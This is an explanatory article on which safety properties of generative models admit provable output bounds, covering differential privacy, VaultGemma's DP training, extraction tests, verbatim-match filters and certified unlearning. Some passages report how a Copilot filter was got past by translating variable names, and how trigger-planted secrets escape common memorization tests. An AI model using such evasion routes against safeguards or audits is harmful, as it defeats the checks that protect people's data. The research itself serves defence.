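# Which Safety Properties of Generative Models Can Have Provable Output Guarantees

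## What a provable output guarantee says

A generative model is a program that produces text, images, code or other material in response to a prompt. It learns to do this from a very large collection of examples, called its training data. Its answers are partly random, so the same prompt can produce different results. Some possible answers are unwanted by almost everyone. A language model may output a stranger's phone number from its training data, reproduce pages of a copyrighted novel, or give working help to someone planning an attack.

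An output guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper bound on the probability that a model's output falls in a specified unwanted set, under stated assumptions. Developers mostly rely on testing to find out how often a model produces unwanted outputs, but researchers have proved bounds in advance for some of them. The idea of such a guarantee is older than language models and comes from the study of statistical databases.

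### Outputs as a probability distribution

A proof needs a mathematical object to stand for the model. For each prompt x, that object is a list of probabilities p(y | x), one for every possible output y. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, write this out for text. A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the prompt and the answer so far, it computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one token at random, adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole answer of L tokens is therefore a product:

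p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_L₋₁)

If an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model gives that answer one time in a hundred.

An unwanted behaviour is then a set E of outputs, and its probability is the sum of p(y | x) over the outputs y in E. The set can be as narrow as one phone number or as broad as every answer that would help a chemist make a nerve agent. Nobody can list every member of a broad set, so Nazeri and colleagues define it through a judge, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. A bound on the probability that a classifier flags an output does not cover harmful outputs that the classifier misses.

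The sum is easy to write down but has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

### Measured rates and proved bounds

Testers therefore sample n answers, count the bad ones and report the failure rate, ideally with a confidence interval. If the answers are independent and none is bad, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper limit of 1 − (α/2)^(1/n) on the failure rate, where α is the chance of error the tester accepts. At 95% confidence, a thousand answers with no failures give a limit of about 0.37%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), a study of very rare errors on school mathematics problems, follows this practice. For a model that made no mistakes in a million samples, it reports an interval from 0 to 0.00053% rather than zero.

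Even that is a weak assurance at the scale of a popular product. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure rate of 0.00053% would mean 5,300 failures in every billion answers. Jones and colleagues also point out that the prompts in the test may differ from the prompts in use, a problem that no sample size can fix. For example, people who want a bad answer will look for prompts that produce it.

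The arithmetic gets even harder when one user or AI agent can make many attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests that divide a long dangerous task into milestones and start the agent at each one from a prepared state. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten tries at each. At 97.5% confidence, these results support the claim that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task within 169 attempts at single milestones, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support the claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's success rate at each milestone is at least as high in the test as in deployment, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. The test cannot check this assumption.

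Limits estimated from samples also hold only up to a confidence level. Nazeri and colleagues contrast them with sound bounds, which hold with certainty. Their algorithm computes a sound lower bound on the probability of harm by exploring part of the tree of possible answers and adding up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. This is useful for showing that a model is unsafe, but a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. To get one the same way, a tester would have to find harmless answers that together account for nearly all of the probability, which is infeasible for all but very short answers.

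The upper limit in an output guarantee comes from how a developer built the model or the system around it. If the proof's assumptions are true, the limit covers even answers that nobody has sampled, but it nearly always applies to a comparison.

### The common form of a bound

Most of the guarantees in this field have the form

P(E) ≤ e^ε · P_ref(E) + δ

P(E) is the probability that the deployed model's output falls in the unwanted set E. P_ref(E) is the same probability for a reference model, which is a real or hypothetical model used for comparison. It might be the model the developer would have got by leaving one person's record out of the training data. The number ε (epsilon) is zero or more and sets the factor e^ε by which P(E) may exceed P_ref(E). This factor is 1 when ε is 0, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 148 when ε is 5. The last term, δ (delta), is a small allowance for rare cases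 in which this factor does not hold.

Suppose the reference model prints a certain phone number with probability one in a million, ε is 1, and δ is one in a billion. The deployed model then prints the number with probability at most 2.718 in a million plus 0.001 in a million, or about 2.72 in a million. If the reference probability were one in a trillion, the first term would be negligible and the bound would be just over one in a billion. The bound is never below δ, however improbable the output is under the reference model.

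The proof can be very short. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, require the deployed model to give each output y at most 2^k times the probability that the reference model gives it. (Here k is measured in bits, so it corresponds to an ε of about 0.69k.) Summing this inequality over the outputs in E gives the bound, with δ equal to zero. The condition doesn't depend on E, so the bound holds for every set of outputs, including sets that nobody thought to test for, and no classifier has to recognise their members.

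However, the bound is useful only when P_ref(E) is small. If ε is 1 and the reference model produces the unwanted output 40% of the time, the right-hand side is 1.09, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Leaving δ aside, the bound rules something out only when P_ref(E) is less than e^(−ε), which is 37% for an ε of 1 and 0.7% for an ε of 5. To guarantee a tiny P(E), a developer needs a reference model that almost never produces the unwanted output.

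Vyas and colleagues describe a case where the deployed model can reproduce a copyrighted text every time without breaking the bound. A user pastes the text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. A model that never saw the text in training will comply, so the bound allows the deployed model to comply too. They consider this the right result because the copy doesn't come from the training data. I think most people would agree when the complaint is about copying from training data.

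 Where the complaint is about the text itself, wherever it came from, a bound against such a reference gives no help.

### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers turned to relative bounds after an absolute one failed. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they could not learn without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet a formal version of this goal, because an attacker may have outside knowledge. If someone already knows that a woman is two inches shorter than the average for her country, releasing the average from a database reveals her height, even if she is not in the database. Dwork proposed instead to limit the added risk a person takes on by being in the database.

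Differential privacy (DP) is the resulting property. A randomised algorithm M has it, with parameters ε and δ, if for every two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Neighbouring datasets are identical except for one record. The inequality has the common form, with the algorithm's run on D′ as the reference. It must hold for every possible pair of neighbours, in either order, not just for the data the developer has. The algorithm's result can be a single statistic or an entire trained model.

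*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) uses a survey method from the 1960s as an introductory example of an algorithm that meets such a condition. Each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. Three is about e^1.1, so ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero. The researcher can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes, because the rate of false answers is known.

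Vadhan also explains why the definition needs a factor. If it had only the additive term δ, and the dataset held n people, then a δ below 1/(2n) would force the results on any two datasets, even two with no record in common, to agree at least half the time, making the algorithm useless. But the definition would allow an algorithm that publishes one random person's full record half the time if δ were above 1/(2n). The factor therefore has to provide the protection, and δ has to be far smaller than 1/n. Vadhan interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophe, such as the release of the whole dataset.

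In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) call values of ε below ten reasonable and values below one strong. An ε of ten allows an output to be about 22,000 times as probable as it is under the reference, so for ε near ten the theorem alone guarantees little unless the reference probability is very small.

By design, DP does not prevent people from learning general knowledge. In Vadhan's example, a study finds that smoking is associated with lung cancer, so anyone who knows that you smoke can infer that your risk is higher. They could have made the same inference if the study had not included your record.

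Post-processing cannot weaken a DP guarantee, which makes DP especially useful for generative models. Post-processing is any later use of a DP result that does not touch the data again. Vadhan proves this by letting F be the later step and T a set of its possible outputs. F's output is in T exactly when M's result is in the set of results that F maps into T, and the definition of DP already covers every set of results. If F is random, the same inequality holds on average. A developer who trains a model with DP can therefore let it answer any prompt, any number of times, under the original ε and δ. The probabilities in the bound are then over the randomness of both training and sampling. If the developer uses the same data again, the losses add up, so k runs of an (ε, δ) algorithm are together, at worst, (kε, kδ).

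### What counts as one record

The definition protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record by choosing the privacy unit. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a banking assistant whose users each have several conversations with it. If the unit is one conversation, a model may still memorise an account number that appears in many of a user's conversations. The guarantee covers that number if the unit is everything from one user.

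Developers also differ in how they allow the record to change between neighbouring datasets. It may be added or removed, replaced with a blank, or replaced with another record. Ponomareva and colleagues count a guarantee of the last type as about twice as strong for the same ε, since replacing a record means removing one and adding another. Two values of ε are comparable only if the unit and the type of change match.

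The protection a guarantee provides depends heavily on its unit. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a Google language model trained with DP from the start. The unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sequences do not correspond to documents, because the training pipeline packs short documents together, splits long ones, and may draw the same document up to seven times. Repeated sequences count as separate units.

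Group privacy gives the protection that remains for several records at once. Vadhan derives it by changing k records one at a time. Each change multiplies the bound by e^ε and adds a little more δ, and after k changes the parameters are at most

(kε, k · e^(kε) · δ)

Ponomareva and colleagues point out that if a system protects single accounts with an ε of 1.0, the ε for a person with two accounts is 2.0. The guarantee is weaker but still holds. The factor it allows grows exponentially with the size of the group. If a document enters VaultGemma's training data seven times, each time in a separate sequence, ε for the group is 14, which allows a factor of about 1.2 million, and the additive term rises to about 0.0009. For eleven sequences, roughly 8,000 words of English, the additive term exceeds 1 and the formula guarantees no protection. Actual leakage may be far smaller, because the formula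 gives a worst-case bound that is often loose, but the theorem for one sequence does not guarantee protection for the author of a long book or a large website.

### Questions to ask of a guarantee

A headline value of ε leaves most of this out. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who guarantees that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, wrote the agency's advice on judging such claims, with a catalogue of common pitfalls. For output guarantees in general, the questions to ask are these:

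- Which outputs are unwanted? Some bounds hold for every set of outputs, others only for what a particular filter or classifier recognises.
- What is the reference model, and how often does it produce the unwanted outputs itself? Without an answer to the second half, a small ε means little.
- Which prompts and which users does the bound cover? In the work of Vyas and colleagues the number of bits k can change from one prompt to the next, so a good value on one prompt is no evidence about another. A DP guarantee for a trained model covers all prompts, but it protects units, and a person may own many of them.
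- What does the proof assume? A DP proof needs the software to add the noise and draw the training batches as the analysis supposes. Other proofs need each protected work to appear only once in the training data, or need the people who ask the questions to behave in a certain way.
- Does the bound survive repeated use? A limit of one in a million for each answer still allows an average of one failure in a million answers. A DP guarantee for the trained model limits the probability of any event in the whole series of answers, however long the series is, but the reference probability in that bound is also for the whole series, and it grows as users keep asking.

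## Memorization: what differentially private training proves

A language model can sometimes repeat a passage of its training data word for word. Training the model with differential privacy lets a developer bound the probability of this. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues described for neural networks in 2016. Google's VaultGemma, which has an ε of 2.0 for single sequences of 1,024 tokens, is a good example because it is the largest open model trained this way from the start.

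### Clipped gradients and added noise

Ordinary training repeats one step many thousands of times. The software takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list with one number for each model parameter. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the parameters to make the examples more probable, and the software changes them slightly in that direction. An unusual example, such as a page with someone's bank details, can have a very large gradient of its own, and ordinary training does not limit how far that gradient moves the model.

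DP-SGD begins by drawing a batch at random, and every example in the dataset has the same small chance of being included. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and an average batch holds 517,989 of them, so the chance is about 1 in 24,500. Over the 100,000 steps of the run, each sequence is drawn about four times on average. The batches differ in size, which slows the hardware down, so Google padded the small ones and truncated the large ones.

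The software then measures the length ‖g‖ of each example's gradient g and shrinks any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C:

g → g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

If C is 1, clipping shortens a gradient of length 5 to length 1 without changing its direction. Adding or removing one example can then shift the batch's total gradient by at most C. Clipping takes more computing resources than ordinary training because the software needs a separate gradient for every example, not just the total.

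The software then adds a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the total, divides the result by the expected batch size and updates the model. VaultGemma's σ, the noise multiplier, was about 0.61. The noisy totals with and without one example therefore follow two bell curves along the direction of that example's gradient, with centres up to 1.6 standard deviations apart. Someone who knew which batch the example would be in could often tell the two cases apart. But the example has only a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any given batch, so random sampling provides much of the protection.

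The last part is accounting, which tracks the total privacy loss over the run. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the observed update's probability with the example in the dataset and its probability without it. Each step uses fresh randomness, so the losses add up. Google's software computed the probability distribution of the total loss, which gave VaultGemma's ε of 2.0 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adding up the worst case of every step would give a far larger ε. The calculation allows for an observer who sees every update, so it also covers someone who downloads the finished model. It doesn't cover the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, which *VaultGemma* describes as non-private.

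This δ is too large for a dataset of 12.7 billion sequences. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4, and the product should be far below 1. An algorithm that did nothing but publish each sequence in full with probability δ would satisfy the same guarantee and expose about 1.4 sequences on average. DP-SGD doesn't fail this way. Its noise is normally distributed, so δ mostly accounts for rare draws in which the privacy loss ends up somewhat above ε. However, this follows from how DP-SGD works, and the values of ε and δ alone don't guarantee it.

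### What counts as extraction

Extraction means getting a model to output a passage of its training data. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and compares its continuation with the other 50. Exact extraction requires every token to match, normally with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Near-verbatim extraction allows a few insertions, deletions or substitutions. Google's test of VaultGemma, for example, accepted differences of up to 10%.

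Probabilistic extraction uses the probability p that the model produces the continuation when it samples tokens at random. The tester can compute p without sampling, by feeding the passage to the model and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the continuation's tokens. The chance of getting the continuation at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so if p is one in a thousand, the continuation has a 95% chance of appearing within 3,000 attempts.

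A match alone doesn't prove memorization, because a good model can also complete text it never saw. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages written after the model's training ended. The tester scores N of these controls and picks an acceptable false-positive rate α. A passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the kth-highest control, where k is α(N + 1) rounded down. If the controls are comparable, the test wrongly flags an unseen passage with probability at most α.

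The comparison matters most for short passages. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 controls from after it. With 10-token endings, the model exactly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the controls, which is the false-positive rate. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single control passage that turned out to have been in the training data in some form.

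Cooper and colleagues also compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. After they removed quotations from older works, the most predictable 50-token passage in each later book had a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Most of this text would never come out in practice, since a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing. Cooper and colleagues now want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for passages that meet the standard and would also almost certainly appear within a realistic number of queries. With 100,000 queries, 12.3% of the novel qualifies word for word, or 18.7% with small differences allowed.

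### The bound on extraction

DP limits extraction through a short argument. Suppose an attacker wants a secret z, such as a phone number, that occurs in one training sequence. The attacker may send any prompts, choose each one in the light of earlier answers, or study the model's parameters, and finally writes down m guesses. All of this is post-processing of the trained model, so the definition of DP applies to the event that z is among the guesses:

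Pr[z guessed, trained with the sequence] ≤ e^ε · Pr[z guessed, trained without it] + δ

A model trained without the sequence gives the attacker no information about z beyond what the other training data and the attacker's own knowledge provide. The probability on the right is therefore at most κ (kappa), the combined probability of the m likeliest guesses given all that knowledge. This gives

P(extraction) ≤ e^ε · κ + δ

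For VaultGemma, e^ε is about 7.4. If an attacker could guess a secret with probability one in a million from a model that hadn't trained on it, training on it raises that to at most 7.4 in a million. Once κ falls below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, δ becomes the larger term, so the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ whether κ is 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻³⁰. The probabilities that Cooper and colleagues found for unseen books suggest that κ will usually be below 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for long passages of prose that occur in one sequence. The δ term doesn't grow with the number of queries. If each of 100,000 attempts has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, κ for the whole attack is at most 10⁻¹⁵ and the bound is still about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

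The probability in this bound is taken over the randomness of both training and generation, so it averages over all the models that the training run could have produced, but the developer releases only one of them. Suppose the bound is 7.4 in a million. By Markov's inequality, the chance that training produces a model that outputs the secret at least 1% of the time is then at most 7.4 in 10,000. An unlucky training run can therefore produce a leaky model without contradicting the theorem, which can't certify a particular set of parameters.

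*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves a general version of the bound and shows that it is tight by constructing a DP algorithm that leaks exactly as much as the bound permits. The algorithm publishes a short list of candidates for the secret, which includes the true one somewhat more often than chance. A better bound for the same baseline therefore has to use facts about the training method beyond its ε and δ.

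They also turn the result into a rule about how unpredictable a secret has to be. With δ at zero, DP keeps the chance of extraction below a risk level τ of up to one half if the secret's min-entropy is at least

ε · log₂e + log₂(m/τ) bits

Min-entropy measures how hard a secret's most likely value is to guess. If that value has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, the secret has 10 bits of min-entropy. For an ε of 2, one guess and a risk of 1%, the rule requires about 9.5 bits. A four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits if all PINs are equally likely, and the bound on an attacker's chance of guessing it in one try is 0.074%. With 100 guesses the bound is 7.4%, though an attacker without the model would succeed 1% of the time.

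In practice, DP-trained models seem to leak much less than the theorem allows. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-410m, with DP at ε from 0.05 to 16 on planted secrets that each occurred up to eight times. They extracted none of the secrets and found no measurable memorization. Without DP, their memorization score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for attacks that only test whether a text was in the training data. The attacks did little better than chance against a Llama model fine-tuned with DP at ε = 10, although the theorem alone guarantees little at that ε.

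The bound also covers only what a model reveals about its training data. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, describe privacy harms that the bound does not cover, such as a model using a photo to work out where someone is, or an AI agent passing on its user's documents.

### What memorization tests can miss

Running common tests on a finished model is not a reliable substitute for training it with DP. Che and colleagues built models on which these tests give the wrong result.

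In one experiment, Che and colleagues planted a secret after a reserved trigger phrase in the training data of two models with about 1.5 billion parameters each. The models returned the secret at least 98% of the time after the trigger, but never when given the opening words of the secret's document, as in an ordinary extraction test. Membership tests look for texts to which the model assigns unusually high probability. For secrets of one or two tokens, the best of the common tests detected only 8% to 23% at a false-positive rate of 5%. LiRA, a stronger test that trains extra models for comparison, detected them all. But when the researchers put an untouched model behind a lookup table that returned the secret on the trigger, LiRA did no better than chance.

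A membership test can also recognise a secret that an attacker can't reliably extract. In one experiment, a model was trained so that each token of a secret was hidden among equally likely decoys, leaving 256 complete candidates. The membership test recognised the secret perfectly, but the model didn't reveal which candidate was real. Even with 16 guesses, the extraction attack succeeded in only one of 16 trials.

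A DP bound covers every prompt, including a trigger that no tester would think of. But the training documents that plant such a trigger contain further copies of the secret, so the bound for a single record doesn't apply to the secret. The bound also doesn't cover a lookup table that someone adds on the server, because the table never went through DP training. Finally, the bound holds only if the software carries out the training correctly, which auditors have to check separately.

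### Passages that occur more than once

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages of its training data and detected no exact or approximate memorization. It detected some in every earlier Gemma model in the comparison, all of which were trained without DP. Google drew the passages evenly across its data sources, so most were probably text that occurs only once or a few times. The guarantee is strongest for such text, and models memorize it least even without DP.

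Repeated text is different, because repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. Google's pipeline draws documents from most sources fewer than three times, but it can draw some up to seven times. Group privacy still gives a bound for k sequences together, with ε multiplied by k. Adding up the δ terms exactly makes the additive term

δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

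Che and colleagues use this form, which is tighter than Vadhan's. For VaultGemma it gives:

| Sequences that contain the passage | ε for the group | Factor e^(kε) | Additive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 4 | 55 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 24 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | above 1 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | above 1 |

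If a long passage appears in seven sequences and its baseline probability is extremely small, the bound is still meaningful, at about 1 in 50,000. A phone number that appears in seven sequences and has a baseline of one in a million has no meaningful bound, because multiplying the baseline by the factor already gives more than 1. The formula gives no protection to any passage that appears in thirteen or more sequences, and at twenty the bound is far above 1.

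The loss of protection remains even when the limit is calculated exactly. Che and colleagues calculated the most that k copies of a text can raise a memorization score, which ranges from 0 to 1, when δ is zero. For two copies at an ε of 1, the limit is 0.632, compared with 0.762 from doubling ε in the formula. For seven copies at an ε of 2, the exact limit is 0.9994, which allows nearly complete memorization.

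The figure of seven also covers only the number of times Google's pipeline may draw one document. A press release, a software licence or a popular poem may be on thousands of web pages, and each page counts as a separate document. Google makes the same distinction informally in its announcement of *VaultGemma*, where it says that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

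*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) tested VaultGemma on this kind of text, using about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public training dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model with the same training data but twice the size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. The study had no access to Google's training data and no control passages, so some of the matches may be predictable text. But one match is the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that no model could predict without having seen it.

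These results are consistent with the theorem, since a passage that occurs five times in one public dataset may occur far more often in 13 trillion tokens. But they show why a privacy promise that cites "no detectable memorization" should also state the privacy unit. A developer who wants the guarantee to cover repeated text has to remove the duplicates before training or choose a larger unit, such as all the data from one user. Google says user-level protection would be better where data clearly belong to particular users.

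### The cost in accuracy

VaultGemma is much weaker than an ordinary model of its size. The table shows percentage scores on four standard tests, with GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, as an older comparison.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
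| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares this to the quality of ordinary models from about five years earlier. DP accounts for only part of the gap, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training data of Gemma 2. The largest loss is in general knowledge, which fits how DP works, since it limits how much the model can learn from any single record, whether that record contains a stranger's phone number or the date of an obscure battle.

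Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, looked at what differentially private models write in place of facts they failed to learn. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles, split the articles into single claims and checked each one against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B and 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles date from after its release. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2% and GPT-2 scored 27.7%, but VaultGemma was still behind Gemma 2 and Gemma 3.

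Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors partly to flatter next-token predictions. The noise in DP training spreads probability over more tokens, many of them wrong, so the model writes something false in place of what it never learned, rather than leaving it out.

They also measured how often a fact has to recur before a DP-trained model learns it. They trained the original small GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, in 15 passes over the data. Without DP, it learned facts that occurred once per pass. At an ε of 30, a fact had to occur 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At an ε of 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts even at that rate. VaultGemma has a much smaller ε and still answers some trivia questions, so these thresholds probably don't carry over to very large-scale training. Training on a hospital's or law firm's small dataset is closer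 to the experiment.

Larger batches help because the useful part of the total grows with the batch while the noise stays the same size. Across a billion parameters, VaultGemma's noise has a total length of roughly 19,000 times C. A thousand clipped gradients add up to at most 1,000 times C, far less than the noise, but half a million can exceed it. Google therefore used 2,048 chips, each of which processed sequences in 64 rounds before every update. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, the 2025 study behind these choices, models the trade-off between computing power, privacy and quality. Its main practical advice is to train a much smaller model with much larger batches than one would without DP.

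That may be why nobody seems to have released a larger language model trained with DP from the start. Google Research's *Security, Privacy and Abuse Prevention* page has posts on private learning from as late as October 2026, but no announcement of a successor to VaultGemma. The strongest public models of late 2026 have no DP guarantee.

Developers can avoid most of the drawbacks of DP training by training an ordinary model first and using DP only for fine-tuning on sensitive data. The guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and the model can still output anything it memorized earlier. DP can also remove most or all of the benefit of fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on articles about new AI products, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. DP fine-tuning resulted in 33.8% with an ε of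 16 and 31.6% with an ε of 8, which is no better than before fine-tuning.

### Blocking verbatim matches

Another defence, which takes much less computation, is to compare the output with the training data and block any copy. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a version of this in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Before the model adds a token, their program checks whether the token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If it would, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The program looks up the runs in a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one, so it blocks every run the table holds. For an 800-gigabyte dataset, the table takes up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 if it holds only runs that occur more than once.

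For exact copies of the runs in the table, the filter gives a stronger guarantee than DP. The probability of producing one is zero, however often the passage occurs in the data, and the guarantee needs no reference model or δ. But the unwanted set is narrow. Ippolito and colleagues found that models got past the filter without being prompted to, by changing punctuation, misspelling a word or writing "&" for "and". GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a similar filter and refused to complete a famous square-root function from the game Quake. When the researchers translated the variable names in the prompt into French, Copilot produced the function with French names.

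A DP bound limits a training record's influence on the model, so it applies however a copy is defined and covers misspelled copies, translations and summaries. The reference probability has to include every version that counts as a match, which makes it somewhat higher, but the inequality still holds when the style changes. A user who downloads the model also can't switch this protection off, whereas they could switch off a filter that runs alongside the model.

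A developer who adds a filter of this kind to a DP-trained model can no longer claim the original ε for the whole system. The filter consults the training data every time the model answers, so it isn't post-processing. If the model avoids an obvious next word, a user can infer that the blocked phrase is probably in the training data, and the presence of a single record may decide whether the filter blocks the phrase.

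## Limiting or removing the influence of chosen training content

A developer has to apply differential privacy during training, but people often learn only afterwards that a model was trained on their data. European data protection law lets them ask for erasure, but deleting the stored file doesn't change a model already trained on it. A developer may also want to know whether records that a stranger planted in the training data could have changed a model's answer.

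### Influence as a comparison

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, define a record's influence by comparing training with it and training without it:

influence = Pr[model answers y to x, trained with the record] − Pr[model answers y to x, trained without it]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. Suppose a training photo of a cat is labelled "chair". A classifier will label that photo a chair only if the photo was in its training data, so the photo's influence on that answer is close to 1. A correctly labelled photo among thousands of other cats has an influence near zero, because the model would have labelled it correctly anyway.

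Developers can make three claims about the influence of training data. A DP guarantee means that the influence of every record was limited during training. Certified unlearning means that a model trained on certain records is now almost indistinguishable from one that wasn't. A certificate against poisoned data means that one particular answer would have been the same whatever an attacker did to a limited number of training records.

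The DP limit can be loose. With an ε of 2 and a negligible δ, it allows one record to raise the probability of an answer from 12% to 88%. The limit is much tighter for outputs that would be very rare without the record.

### Certified unlearning

Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data and S the records to remove, called the forget set. An unlearning algorithm U takes the trained model A(D) and modifies it. Triantafillou and colleagues give the usual definition, which borrows its form from DP. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every dataset D, forget set S and set R of possible models,

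Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. Here D∖S is the data without the forget set. Outputs are post-processing of the model, so the bound carries over to them.

As with DP, the bound is relative, in this case to the retrained model. If that model can still output a fact because other documents contain it, the unlearned model should be able to output it too.

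*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which the reference can be the output of any algorithm that does not use S, such as training a model without S and then applying the same unlearning procedure. A procedure that replaced every model with the same blank one would fully meet this definition, so a certificate of this type should be reported with the model's accuracy.

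Researchers disagree about whether DP training already counts as unlearning. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, say it doesn't, because forgetting requires a record to contribute nothing and DP allows a small contribution. Koloskova and colleagues accept a positive ε and count DP as unlearning that needs no further noise when a request arrives. Whether DP training is enough in practice depends on how many records the request covers, because group privacy multiplies ε by that number. When Koloskova and colleagues tested DP on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, accuracy never passed 20%, even with a very weak guarantee (an ε of 50 for the whole forget set). Their own method reached 60% with an ε of 1.

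### Exact removal by retraining

Retraining from scratch on the remaining data gives an ε and δ of zero. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation this takes with SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The developer splits the data into separate shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' predictions, for example by majority vote. Each record affects only one model, so removing it requires retraining only that model. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time, saving a copy of the model before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy not trained on the record.

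With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image dataset, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 points. Spread at random, 39 requests hit about 17 of the 20 shards, so most of the models need at least some retraining. Smaller shards would speed up retraining, but each model would then learn from even less data. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss of accuracy to about two points, but then the guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data.

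The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls the overhead of this approach prohibitive for large language models. Two newer designs make exact removal possible for large models under narrower conditions.

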